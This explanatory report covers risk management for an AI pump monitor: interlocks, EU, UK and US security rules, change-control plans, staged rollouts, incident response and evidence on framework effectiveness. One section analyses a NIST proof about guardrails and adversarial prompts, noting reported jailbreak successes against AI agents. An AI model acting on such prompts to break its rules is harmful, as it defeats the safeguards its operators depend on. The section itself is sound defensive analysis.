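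With this arrangement, the team has to prove only that the controller keeps the equipment within its limits, not that the model is always right. Engineers have decades of experience proving this for simple logic. The controller needs its own sensor and power supply, or one fault could disable both it and the model.

On the pump monitor, the controller could be an interlock in the wiring. It lets a monitor stop its pump only while the other pump is delivering water, and never lets both pumps stop at once. Suppose the standby pump fails to start 2% of the time. Without the interlock, about 105 of the 5,256 false stops a year would then cut off the water. An interlock that fails one time in 100 would reduce that to about one a year.

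The interlock is needed more often when the model makes more mistakes, so the quality of the model still matters. With the second check, the same interlock would let through only about one cut-off every ten years.

The interlock also reduces the damage from a stolen signing key. The thief could stop both pumps only at the sites where the interlock had failed, about 50 instead of all 5,000. A stuck interlock gives no sign of trouble, so somebody has to test each one regularly.

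The method works well for pumps because a simple measurement shows whether water is flowing. It is harder to apply to cars. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for safety-related AI in road vehicles, has to cover models that recognise pedestrians, and no simple switch can detect a pedestrian. A conventional controller can limit how hard a car brakes after a false detection, but it cannot respond to a person the model missed unless it has another way to detect them.

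### Controls that work against each other

A control against one risk can make another worse, and a fail-safe stop is the clearest example. If the monitor stopped its pump whenever it lost the sensor signal, an attacker could shut off the water by cutting the sensor cable. If it stopped the pump whenever it lost the cloud service, an attacker could stop the whole fleet by flooding that service with traffic, without breaking into any monitor.

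If the monitor instead keeps the pump running when it loses its sensor, an attacker can switch off the protection by cutting the same cable. Keeping a water pump running is still usually the better choice, because one unprotected pump does less harm than a district without water, and the temperature switch still works. If a machine could crush somebody's hand, the team should have it stop when the monitor loses its sensor.

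Access controls can also lock out authorized staff. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, reports that in July 2026 attackers disrupted operations in the water sector by changing passwords to disconnect networked controllers. An attack on a monitor that locks its account after five wrong passwords would be simpler, since anyone who can reach the login page can lock out the utility's staff. A physical reset button inside a locked cabinet would let the staff back in.

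Other conflicts are less dramatic. Isolating the monitors from the internet keeps attackers away but also blocks security updates and the data that would reveal drift. The second signal gives attackers another target, because anyone who can hold the current reading at "normal" can prevent every stop. The interlock protects the water supply by keeping a damaged pump running when the standby fails, which may destroy the pump.

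A team can find many of these conflicts by asking of each control who could trigger it deliberately and what happens if it operates on every unit at once. Where two controls conflict, the team should record which harm it decided to accept.

### What the EU makes compulsory

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes many of these security controls legally required. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including industrial products, but excludes some products with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

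| What the Act requires | On the pump monitor |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable flaws at the time of sale | Check every software library against public lists of flaws |
| Secure default settings | Give each unit its own password |
| Protection against unauthorised access and tampering | Accept only signed updates |
| Availability of essential functions, even after an attack | Keep monitoring when the network is flooded with traffic |
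| As little harm as possible to other devices and networks | Limit the traffic a hijacked unit can send |
| Records of relevant security events | Log access and changes to settings |
| Security updates during the support period | Supply them without delay and normally free of charge |
| An inventory of software components | Include the library that runs the model |

The manufacturer applies these requirements according to its assessment of cybersecurity risk, and must explain in writing why it considers any of them irrelevant. The support period must normally be at least five years, and longer if the product can be expected to stay in use beyond that, as a pump monitor would. The Act generally favours automatic updates, but its recitals make an exception for industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations.

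None of the requirements covers model accuracy. A monitor that stops healthy pumps every week could still comply fully, as long as no attacker caused the stops.

The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that reporting obligations took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The obligations cover products already on the market, so they would apply to any of the 10,000 monitors sold in the EU. The design requirements will apply to those older units only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after the 2027 date. A new AI model that let an alert-only monitor stop pumps might well count as a substantial modification, because it would change the product's purpose.

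The standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 of them. The first European standard to support the Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. As under the AI Act, a standard brings a presumption of compliance only after its reference appears in the Official Journal.

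### What the UK and the US require

The UK's rules are narrower. Since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, makers of consumer connected products have had to avoid universal default and easily guessed passwords, publish a way to report security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period, so a thermostat maker could lawfully promise one year of updates. The rules do not cover the pump monitor because it is not a consumer product.

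The US has no general federal law on the security of connected products. Its best-known scheme, the Cyber Trust Mark, is a voluntary label for consumer wireless devices. Under a rule that took effect in August 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) plans to pair the mark with a code that links to a public registry of security information. The label's criteria draw on NIST's IR 8425.

The scheme has moved slowly, so for now a buyer can conclude nothing from a missing mark. The FCC named a new lead administrator in April (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). In November, Geller (2026) reported in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the commission was seeking comments on basic matters such as the label's design, renewals and checks after sale.

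Federal purchasing rules have more force. Under the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, agencies generally may not buy or use connected devices that would prevent them from following NIST's guidelines, unless they grant a waiver. GAO found that none of the 22 agencies it reviewed had reported a waiver. But it also found that only seven fully met the government's rules for keeping an inventory of networked devices, and an agency without an inventory has little way of knowing whether it needs a waiver.

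The guidelines behind the law are changing. SC Media's *NIST seeks public feedback on updated IoT security guidelines* (2026) describes a June draft of SP 800-213 that covers whole products, not just devices. In August, NIST (2026) began revising the accompanying catalogue of requirements and asked whether to widen its scope in the same way. A manufacturer that sells to federal agencies should therefore expect questions about its app and cloud service as well as the device on the pump.

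Some states go further than the federal government. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since January 2020, and its law is not limited to consumer products. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets the standard if each unit has a unique password or makes the user set a new one before first use. The law would probably cover the pump monitor if the manufacturer sold it to a California utility.

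## Managing updates, monitoring, incidents and retirement

A year after the pump monitor's launch, the manufacturer will probably have sent out new firmware and a new model, each monitor will have adjusted itself to its own pump, and some utilities will have replaced motors or changed pump speeds. These changes make the launch tests much less informative about the monitors in service.

Medical regulators have the same difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, but makers of AI-enabled devices expect theirs to change (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

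Under the "dynamic" principle in ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should detect changes in its risks and respond in good time, and Manage 4.1 in the AI RMF covers change management for devices in service. Neither document explains which changes need a new assessment, so the team has to decide. It needs a separate procedure for each of three kinds of change:

| | Maker's update | Learning on the unit | Change in the surroundings |
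|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A retrained model | A baseline that follows the pump's vibration | A new motor |
| What triggers a new assessment | Any difference in the model's outputs or in the code that controls the relay | The baseline reaches a set limit | A condition outside the tested range, or a rise in unfamiliar windows |
| What may change without one | Code that leaves every output the same | The baseline, within its limit | Anything inside the tested conditions |
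| How to go back | Reinstall the previous model | Restore a baseline that a technician has confirmed | Switch to alerts only until somebody has checked the pump |

### Updates from the manufacturer

A security patch for the login page should not require another year-long field trial. To check that the patch has not affected the model's behavior, the team can run its fixed set of recorded windows on a patched monitor. If every output matches the old one and the monitor still finishes each window in time, the earlier evidence about the model remains valid, and the team only has to test what the patch changed. If any output differs, the team should treat the patched version as a new model and restart the count of trouble-free hours.

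Going back to an earlier version takes some preparation. Many devices reject firmware older than the version they have, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. The manufacturer can still restore an old model by signing it again as part of a new release that keeps the security fixes. Each monitor should also store the previous model together with the baseline it learned while using that model. Otherwise, it would spend weeks relearning its pump after the rollback. If new firmware fails to start, the monitor has to restore the old version by itself, because it can no longer receive commands.

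### Learning on the unit

A monitor adjusts its baseline without anyone at the manufacturer approving each change, so the team has to set limits in advance. In the earlier example, wear added 0.01 mm/s a day to a healthy vibration of 2 mm/s, and the monitor never reported it. Suppose the baseline may move no more than 0.5 mm/s from the value a technician confirmed at installation. It then reaches 2.5 mm/s around day 70, and the monitor stops adjusting it and requests an inspection. If nobody comes, the monitor reports a fault around day 150, when the vibration passes 3.5 mm/s.

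The limit catches slow wear, but it also requires a technician to visit any pump whose healthy vibration shifts by more than 0.5 mm/s, for example after a change of speed.

The monitor should keep the baseline from the last inspection that found the pump healthy. Restoring yesterday's baseline would achieve very little, because it contains almost all of the same error.

### Changes around the pump

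When a utility fits a new motor, the firmware and model stay the same, so the manufacturer's release process does not trigger a new assessment. The manufacturer learns of the change only if the utility reports it, as their contract should require, or if the monitor starts to flag more windows of data as unfamiliar.

The pattern across the fleet can help identify the cause. If unfamiliar windows become more common on one pump, something has probably changed at that site. If they become more common on every monitor from one production batch, the sensors may be ageing.

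Reinstalling an earlier model would not help with a new motor, because that model was no better suited to it. The safer response is to remove the monitor's ability to stop the pump, have a technician confirm that the pump is healthy, and let the monitor learn a new baseline.

### Change plans for medical devices

The most developed procedure for changing a machine-learning model comes from medical device regulation. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a maker's planned changes together with the original device. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022.

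The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the FDA kept them when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. A description of modifications lists each planned change. A modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release it, under four headings. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The pump monitor is not a medical device, but its manufacturer could borrow the structure:

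| Part of the plan | Possible entry for the pump monitor |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model to reduce false stops, and let each baseline move by up to 0.5 mm/s |
| Protocol: data management | Keep the test pumps' recordings away from the people who train the model |
| Protocol: retraining | Retrain after collecting recordings from 50 more faulty bearings, or when drift appears |
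| Protocol: performance evaluation | Catch at least as many faults as before, with fewer false stops |
| Protocol: update procedures | Release to a small group first, tell the utilities what has changed and keep the old model ready |
| Impact assessment | Check whether a new model makes the learned baselines useless |

For performance evaluation, the FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the latest version, to prevent small losses from accumulating. Suppose the pump monitor's team accepts any update whose detection rate is at most one percentage point below the last version's. After five updates, detection could fall from 95% to 90%, doubling missed faults from 10 to 20 a year, even though every update had passed. Comparison with the original would expose the decline.

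A plan can cover learning on the device as well as updates from the manufacturer. The FDA asks manufacturers to state which changes happen automatically and which will differ between devices, and suggests setting clear boundaries for the automatic ones. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

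The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan lets the maker release a retrained model if it raises fewer false alarms and detects instability about as well as before. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot use the plan to advertise this new ability, because the plan did not include it. Likewise, allowing an alert-only pump monitor to stop its pump should require a full assessment.

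*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The developers also compared the two versions' performance in subgroups of patients.

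*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. The researchers see a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some makers may not intend to change their models, so the 5.4% does not show how many devices need a plan and lack one.

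### ISO 14971 and its companion for machine learning

A device maker with a change control plan still needs a risk process. For medical devices, that process usually follows ISO 14971, and the FDA expects makers to use their existing process to develop the modification protocol. For machine learning, the FDA refers makers to a companion guide, AAMI CR 34971, which the British standards body later issued as BS/AAMI 34971. Roughly, ISO 14971 provides the method, the companion guide helps a team identify how a learned model can cause harm, and the plan sets out which changes the maker may introduce.

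The companion guide, quoted in *AI in imaging*, warns that machine learning systems can create safety risks by "learning incorrectly" and that an AI system can amplify errors into large-scale harm. The pump monitor could learn to treat wear as normal, and the whole fleet could receive a faulty model.

ISO 14971 defines risk in terms of harm, while ISO/IEC 23894 defines it in terms of an organization's objectives. A manufacturer that uses a medical device change plan in its ISO/IEC 23894 records should therefore assess harm to people separately from the effect on its own objectives. Otherwise, an update that saves the company money could look acceptable even if it left more households without water.

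The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment do not. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed those definitions must be. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also issued guidance on change plans, but it covers only software changes.

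### A three-day release to 100 monitors

Laboratory tests can miss a problem that appears only on certain pumps, so the manufacturer should send an update to a small group before the rest of the fleet. For example, it could update 100 monitors, watch them for three days and halt the release if there are too many false stops.

At the low cut-off, the normal rate is one false stop per million windows. In three days, 100 monitors check 100 × 3 × 1,440 = 432,000 windows, so the team should expect 0.43 false stops. If the update makes false stops ten times as common, the team should expect 4.3.

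If the stops occur independently and m is the expected number, the chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m). Halting at the second stop would therefore catch the faulty update about 93% of the time, but would also halt about 7% of sound updates. Halting at the first stop would catch the faulty update almost 99% of the time, but would halt 35% of sound updates.

A larger group improves both figures:

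| Monitors in the group | Halt at | Chance of catching the faulty update | Chance of halting a sound update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 stops | 93% | 7% |
| 200 | 4 stops | 97% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 5 stops | 99.6% | 1.1% |

With 300 monitors, the team expects 1.3 false stops without a fault and about 13 with one, a difference that chance alone rarely produces. But a faulty update then causes about 13 false stops during the trial instead of four. If the manufacturer sent it to all 10,000 monitors at once, it would cause about 432 in three days.

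A smaller fault is much harder to catch. If the update only doubled the rate of false stops, it would add more than 5,000 a year across the fleet, but the trial with 100 monitors would detect the fault just 21% of the time. To detect a doubling reliably, the team could follow the first trial with 1,000 monitors for three weeks. It should expect about 30 false stops from a sound update and 60 from the faulty one. Halting the update at 44 false stops would catch the fault about 99% of the time and halt a sound update about 1% of the time.

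An urgent security fix cannot wait three weeks. The manufacturer should therefore release security patches separately from new models whenever it can.

Better monitors make the trial less informative because they produce fewer false stops to count. At the medium cut-off, the fleet normally has 1,000 false stops a year, so 100 monitors should produce 0.08 in three days. A tenfold increase would raise that to 0.8, and the two-stop rule would catch it only 20% of the time. The team can learn more by counting single bad windows, which are much more common than three in a row, and comparing the count with the previous week's on the same pumps.

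The trial cannot measure missed faults. Only about 200 of the 10,000 pumps develop a fault each year, so 100 pumps would average 0.016 faults in three days. The team therefore has to test detection on recorded faults before the release. It should also choose trial sites with different motors and operating conditions, and should never update the main pump and its standby at the same time.

### Monitoring with little data

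After the release, the manufacturer needs data from the whole fleet, but a full record would be large and many pump rooms have only a slow mobile connection. If each window contains 4,096 two-byte readings, one monitor produces about 12 megabytes a day and the fleet produces 118 gigabytes.

Each monitor could send a 200-byte daily summary with its model version, its baseline, and the numbers of faulty and unfamiliar windows. The summaries would total 2 megabytes a day for the entire fleet. When a monitor stops its pump, it can also send the three windows that caused the stop and the ten before them, about 106 kilobytes in total.

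Data from stops reveals false stops but not missed faults, because a monitor that misses a fault sends no report. The manufacturer can find missed faults through the utilities' repair records. Whenever a technician replaces a bearing, it checks whether the monitor had reported a fault. Each monitor could also send one randomly chosen window a day, which would help the team notice a change in the signal before it causes errors.

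The team should also count monitors that send no data. A weak signal, a crash or an attack may stop a unit from reporting, so the average of the remaining units could overstate how well the fleet is working.

For home devices, privacy may constrain monitoring more than bandwidth does. A thermostat maker may need to know only how often residents override the model, so the thermostat could count the overrides itself and send a weekly total without the times.

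Randomised response gives more protection. Suppose each thermostat reports whether its resident overrode the model that day. Half the time, chosen at random, it reports the truth, and otherwise it reports a random "yes" or "no". No single report proves whether a resident overrode the model. If y is the share of "yes" reports, the maker can estimate the true share as 2y − 0.5.

The added noise makes the estimate less precise. If the true share is 5%, the estimate from 1,000 thermostats has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, so the maker would notice a rise to 20% but could easily miss a rise to 8%. With 10,000 thermostats, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. Daily reports from one house would also gradually weaken the protection, so the maker should limit how often it asks.

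### What NIST's proof establishes

In June, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. NIST says it shows that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts (text written to make an AI system break its rules), but the theorem is narrower than that.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a fixed checker that verifies statements about forbidden prompts, such as "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". This statement must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them but only finitely many programs of length n or less.

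Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A short program could then search through all the prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt. The program only needs to contain n and some fixed instructions, so for a large n it is much shorter than n. But it has output a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true.

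Vassilev proved that every fixed checker leaves some truth about forbidden prompts unverified. In the proof, that truth concerns a prompt's complexity, not whether a filter would block it. A filter that rejected every prompt would block that one too, so the proof alone doesn't show that some prompt will always get past a useful set of guardrails. The best support for that conclusion is practical experience. Vassilev cites a growing body of successful attacks, including some with a near-perfect success rate against AI agents.

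Vassilev suggests that adding newly discovered attacks to the rules "may be effective", but did not prove that continuous updating works. In its announcement, NIST recommends continuously searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly.

The advice is sensible for a home assistant built on a language model, because it reads text from strangers. The pump monitor does not accept prompts, and the reasons to monitor it are drift, wear and ordinary software flaws. Its manufacturer can still use the advice on limiting damage, because the interlock keeps the water on whether an attack, a bad update or a broken sensor caused the false stop.

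### When many pumps stop at once

Suppose 40 pumps in six districts stop within an hour. The cause might be a faulty update, a stolen signing key or a dip in the power supply, and the right response depends on which it is. If the update is at fault, the manufacturer should send the previous model through the update channel, but it can no longer trust that channel if somebody has stolen the key.

The incident plan should therefore begin with a step that is safe in either case. Staff at each site could use a physical switch to disconnect the monitor's stop relay, then restart the pump if it shows no sign of damage. Meanwhile, the manufacturer should halt any release in progress. It should copy the logs from several affected monitors before restoring an earlier version, because restoring it may erase the evidence.

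The utility and the manufacturer should agree in advance on who may order each step and who informs households without water, which falls under Manage 4.3. The EU's 24-hour deadline for an early warning may pass before anyone knows the cause, so the first report should separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects.

Under Manage 2.3, an organisation follows a procedure to respond to and recover from a risk it did not previously know about. Afterwards, the team should check whether any row in its mapping ought to have covered the incident. If one should have, its test or threshold needs to change. If none should have, the mapping is missing a risk. The team should review near misses in the same way. For example, if the interlock prevented a faulty monitor from cutting off a district's water, the team should still review the monitor's failure.

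NIST is working on more detailed guidance. Its November report, IR 8621, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It collects views from a May workshop attended by more than 400 people and identifies future work, including evidence collection, information sharing, and a clearer division of responsibilities among the developers, deployers and users of models. Clear responsibilities matter for the pump monitor because the model supplier, the manufacturer and the utility may each hold part of the evidence.

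NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, proposes separating work on cyber attacks from work on misuse and malfunction. A device team may not know for hours which kind of incident it faces, so its plan should have a single starting point for both. Until NIST updates its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, a manufacturer can use the current third revision for attacks and add its own steps for model failures.

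### When support ends

A manufacturer that sells the pump monitor for eight years and supports each unit for ten needs people who can build, test and sign updates for 18 years after the first sale. Some monitors will stay in use after updates end. They can still stop their pumps, but nobody will fix newly discovered flaws or check the fleet for drift.

To retire the monitors safely under Govern 1.7, the manufacturer could send a final update that removes their ability to stop the pump, turns off remote access and restores the last baseline a technician confirmed. The fixed vibration alarm would keep working. The manufacturer should list the functions that will remain and announce the retirement date early enough for utilities to budget for replacements, perhaps two years ahead.

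Closing the cloud service causes a different problem if alerts reach the control room through it. The monitor may detect a failing bearing, but nobody will receive the alert. The design therefore needs a local connection to the control room or at least a warning light on the pump. Before closing the service, the team should block test units from reaching it for a month and check that alerts still arrive. The team should also set those units' clocks several years ahead, because a security certificate that expires after the closure could break a local connection that worked during the test.

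Deciding whether to keep or destroy the signing key is harder. A thief could use a retained key against any monitor that accepts updates, but without the key nobody can fix a serious flaw discovered later. The manufacturer should keep the key and continue paying to protect it until few monitors remain and none can stop a pump, at which point destroying it makes sense.

The utility should also erase network passwords and other site data before selling or scrapping a monitor, and cancel the monitor's access to the utility's systems. A monitor that has lost its connection will not receive the final update, so a technician has to install the update on site or remove the monitor.

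A bankrupt manufacturer may have no staff left to do any of this. The utilities can reduce that risk by requiring the manufacturer to prepare and sign the final update in advance and leave it with a third party, along with instructions for installing it without the cloud service. The manufacturer would have to prepare a new version for each major release, and the utilities should test it on a few pumps while the manufacturer still has staff who can help if it fails.

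## Whether this work makes deployed devices more secure or reliable

No published study appears to measure whether following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 23894 makes connected devices, or any other kind of AI system, more secure or reliable. A direct study would compare organisations that follow one of the documents with similar organisations that do not, or the same organisations before and after they start. It would count compromises, failures or recalls, or measure the time taken to repair faults.

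Newer guidance is no better tested. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) reconciles the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act in a single scheme, but acknowledges that no long-term field study or controlled experiment has validated the scheme. The indirect evidence comes from research on AI incidents, the wording of the guidance documents and older security schemes.

### AI incidents and the NIST outcomes

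Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, which examines systems that had already failed. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and harms. They removed older incidents, scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used keywords and the database's labels to look for evidence of measures that the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and EU data protection law call for after release. For example, they counted any mention of a recall, suspension or shutdown as evidence that the company had withdrawn the system.

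Companies had withdrawn or suspended the system in 57.5% of the incidents, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Only 9.4% of the incidents showed evidence of continuous monitoring. (Mumtaz and colleagues number the Manage entries differently from NIST, so a device team should go by the descriptions.)

The company's own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. Of the 24, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with the AI RMF, compared with 58.1% of the rest. For the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, the figures were 87.5% and 5.3%.

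Part of the second gap comes from how Mumtaz and colleagues coded the incidents. They used the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an incident that the company detected itself was almost bound to score well. They acknowledge that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses many incidents that companies detect and fix before anyone outside hears of them.

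The study also lacks data on which companies followed the AI RMF. Some could not have, because the sample begins three years before NIST published it. All of the incidents happened before the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems took effect. "Non-compliant" therefore means that the reports showed no sign of a measure, not that a company had broken a rule. A news story about a faulty camera would seldom mention the maker's incident plan, even if the plan was good.

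A sample that contains only failures also cannot show how often systems fail. Suppose, to simplify, that 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%, came from companies with monitoring and the rest from companies without it. If companies with monitoring also make up 5% of all companies, they have as many incidents per company as the others. If they make up 20%, they have about a fifth as many, and if they make up only 1%, they have about five times as many. Nobody knows the true share, so the incidents are consistent with all three possibilities.

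The study is still useful to a device maker because it shows that outsiders revealed 95% of these public incidents. The maker therefore needs a way for householders, technicians and researchers to report problems, and someone to read the reports.

### Counting adopters and scoring maturity

Surveys count how many companies say they use a framework, and maturity models grade how thoroughly a company uses it, but neither measures whether the company's devices fail less often.

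*Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) presents a maturity model for the AI RMF. An evaluator scores statements about a company's practices from 1 to 5, based on how many relevant subcategories the company covers, how robust its practices are and how diverse a group of people it consults. A company that documents its security risks but not its fairness risks gets less credit than one that documents both. The scoring takes a great deal of personal judgement, as the paper acknowledges. The pump monitor's manufacturer could earn a 5 for documenting security issues "regularly" even if it left those issues unresolved.

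Two assessors may also disagree about the same company. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares several ways of assessing AI security and classifies the AI RMF as guidance that depends heavily on the assessor. The AI RMF has no mechanism for turning evidence, such as a test log, into a result that a second assessor would reproduce. The paper uses the comparison to introduce a rival method, but the criticism is consistent with NIST's decision to leave thresholds to the user.

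*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance with AI security standards, including the AI RMF. This makes future studies harder, because researchers have to know who has adopted the framework before they can compare adopters with others.

Suppose, for example, that doing the work properly halves a maker's serious failures, from ten a year to five. Suppose also that 40% of the makers that claim to follow the framework have only written the documents, and that 20% of those that make no claim do equivalent work under another name. Makers that claim to follow the framework would then average seven failures a year (60% × 5 + 40% × 10), and the others would average nine (20% × 5 + 80% × 10). A study that relied on the makers' claims would find a 22% reduction instead of the real 50%, and a small study might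 miss the effect.

### Auditing the text for gaps

Several researchers have examined the documents instead of the organisations that use them. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) audited the AI RMF along with a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI (ALTAI), but not ISO/IEC 23894. They report in their abstract that the AI RMF "fails to address" 69.23% of the risks they identified.

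Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation exactly as written could weaken security or expose sensitive data. They gave each concern a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, then used both to rate it from low to extremely high. Many of their concerns about the AI RMF involve vague wording, such as "acceptable limits" without a stated limit or "regular tracking" without a frequency.

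The researchers agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.88 for the AI RMF on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But five people with similar training can agree on a concern that would never cause a problem, so four industry experts also reviewed the concerns. Each review took about an hour, so the experts saw only part of the list, mainly the more serious concerns. Madhavan and colleagues kept a concern only if at least three of the four experts accepted it.

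The final list has 136 concerns, 78 of them about the AI RMF. The 69.23% is the share of those 78 rated high or extremely high, not the share that NIST left open. So a document with one serious concern and no others would score 100%, while one with 50 serious concerns and 50 moderate ones would score 50%.

The published percentages also do not match the counts in the study's first version:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
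|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

By these counts the three documents are nearly equal, so the ranking in the abstract no longer holds. The discussion in the same version gives a third figure for the AI RMF, 56.41%. Madhavan and colleagues kept 69.23% in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

Two of the study's other measures have similar problems. The "attack vector" index is highest for ALTAI, at 0.51, but the study did not test any attacks to calculate it. The index rises when most of a document's concerns share one cause, and 19 of ALTAI's 28 concerns involve under-defined processes. The "root cause" scores for each document always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. The average is 0.25 for the AI RMF, which has four causes, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has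 three. A buyer should not read either measure as a measure of danger.

Even a perfect count of gaps would be weak evidence of how secure or reliable devices are. Madhavan and colleagues assumed that an organisation follows each document exactly and has no other controls. The pump monitor's manufacturer can close the gap left by "regular tracking" with one sentence requiring a check of the monitor's false stops every morning. It will probably also use more detailed security catalogues. A manufacturer can also ignore a flawless document.

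The real incidents in the audit do not connect the gaps to failures either. For the AI RMF, they include the 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem and the fatal crash of an Uber test car. Both happened before NIST published the framework, so neither company could have been following it. Madhavan and colleagues stress that these documents may serve their original purposes well. They object to organisations treating the documents as security standards.

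They also cite an earlier audit of three digital compliance standards that identified 148 issues, including vague requirements, no guidance on responding quickly to threats and no provision for continuous monitoring. An organisation could comply fully with such a standard and still be insecure. This is a good argument against treating compliance as proof of security, but it does not show how often compliant organisations are breached because of these gaps.

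A device team can make the best use of these audits by writing down its own number wherever the auditors found a vague phrase.

### Testing five basic controls

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has better outcome data than any AI framework. It certifies that an organisation has five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt installation of security updates. The basic certificate relies on a verified self-assessment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

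*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, tested whether the five controls would work if a firm applied them. The team drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 published over two years, and studied four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged what the controls would do about each one.

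| Effect of the controls | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

The result was similar across the four firms, with 62% to 72% of vulnerabilities fully mitigated at each. Security updates contributed the most. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), cites this research as showing that "99%" of vulnerabilities were mitigated, but that figure includes partial mitigation.

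The main weakness is that Such and colleagues reviewed the firms' systems on paper and through interviews, without attacking them. They also assumed almost perfect use of the controls, but a firm that installs updates three months late would get much less protection. They left out phishing, insiders and skilled attackers who choose a particular target. The sampled vulnerabilities are also old; *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) dates them to 2013 and 2014.

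For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, the firm's protection depended on another company releasing a fix. A utility with pump monitors is in the same position, because it cannot write the update itself. The two vulnerabilities that the controls did nothing about came from devices or software that could not be repaired, only replaced. A customer's good security habits therefore cannot make up for a maker that stops issuing updates.

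### Insurance claims and careful firms

The strongest-looking evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance. DSIT cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later put the figure at 92%, using data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In an October 2024 speech, a UK government minister cited the 92% in response to doubts about whether the scheme works, saying "we can now prove that it does".

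The data cannot prove that certification improves security, because organisations chose whether to get certified. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Organisations that volunteer for a security scheme are probably more careful than the rest. In DSIT's survey, certificate holders rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never held one. The certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the five controls anyway.

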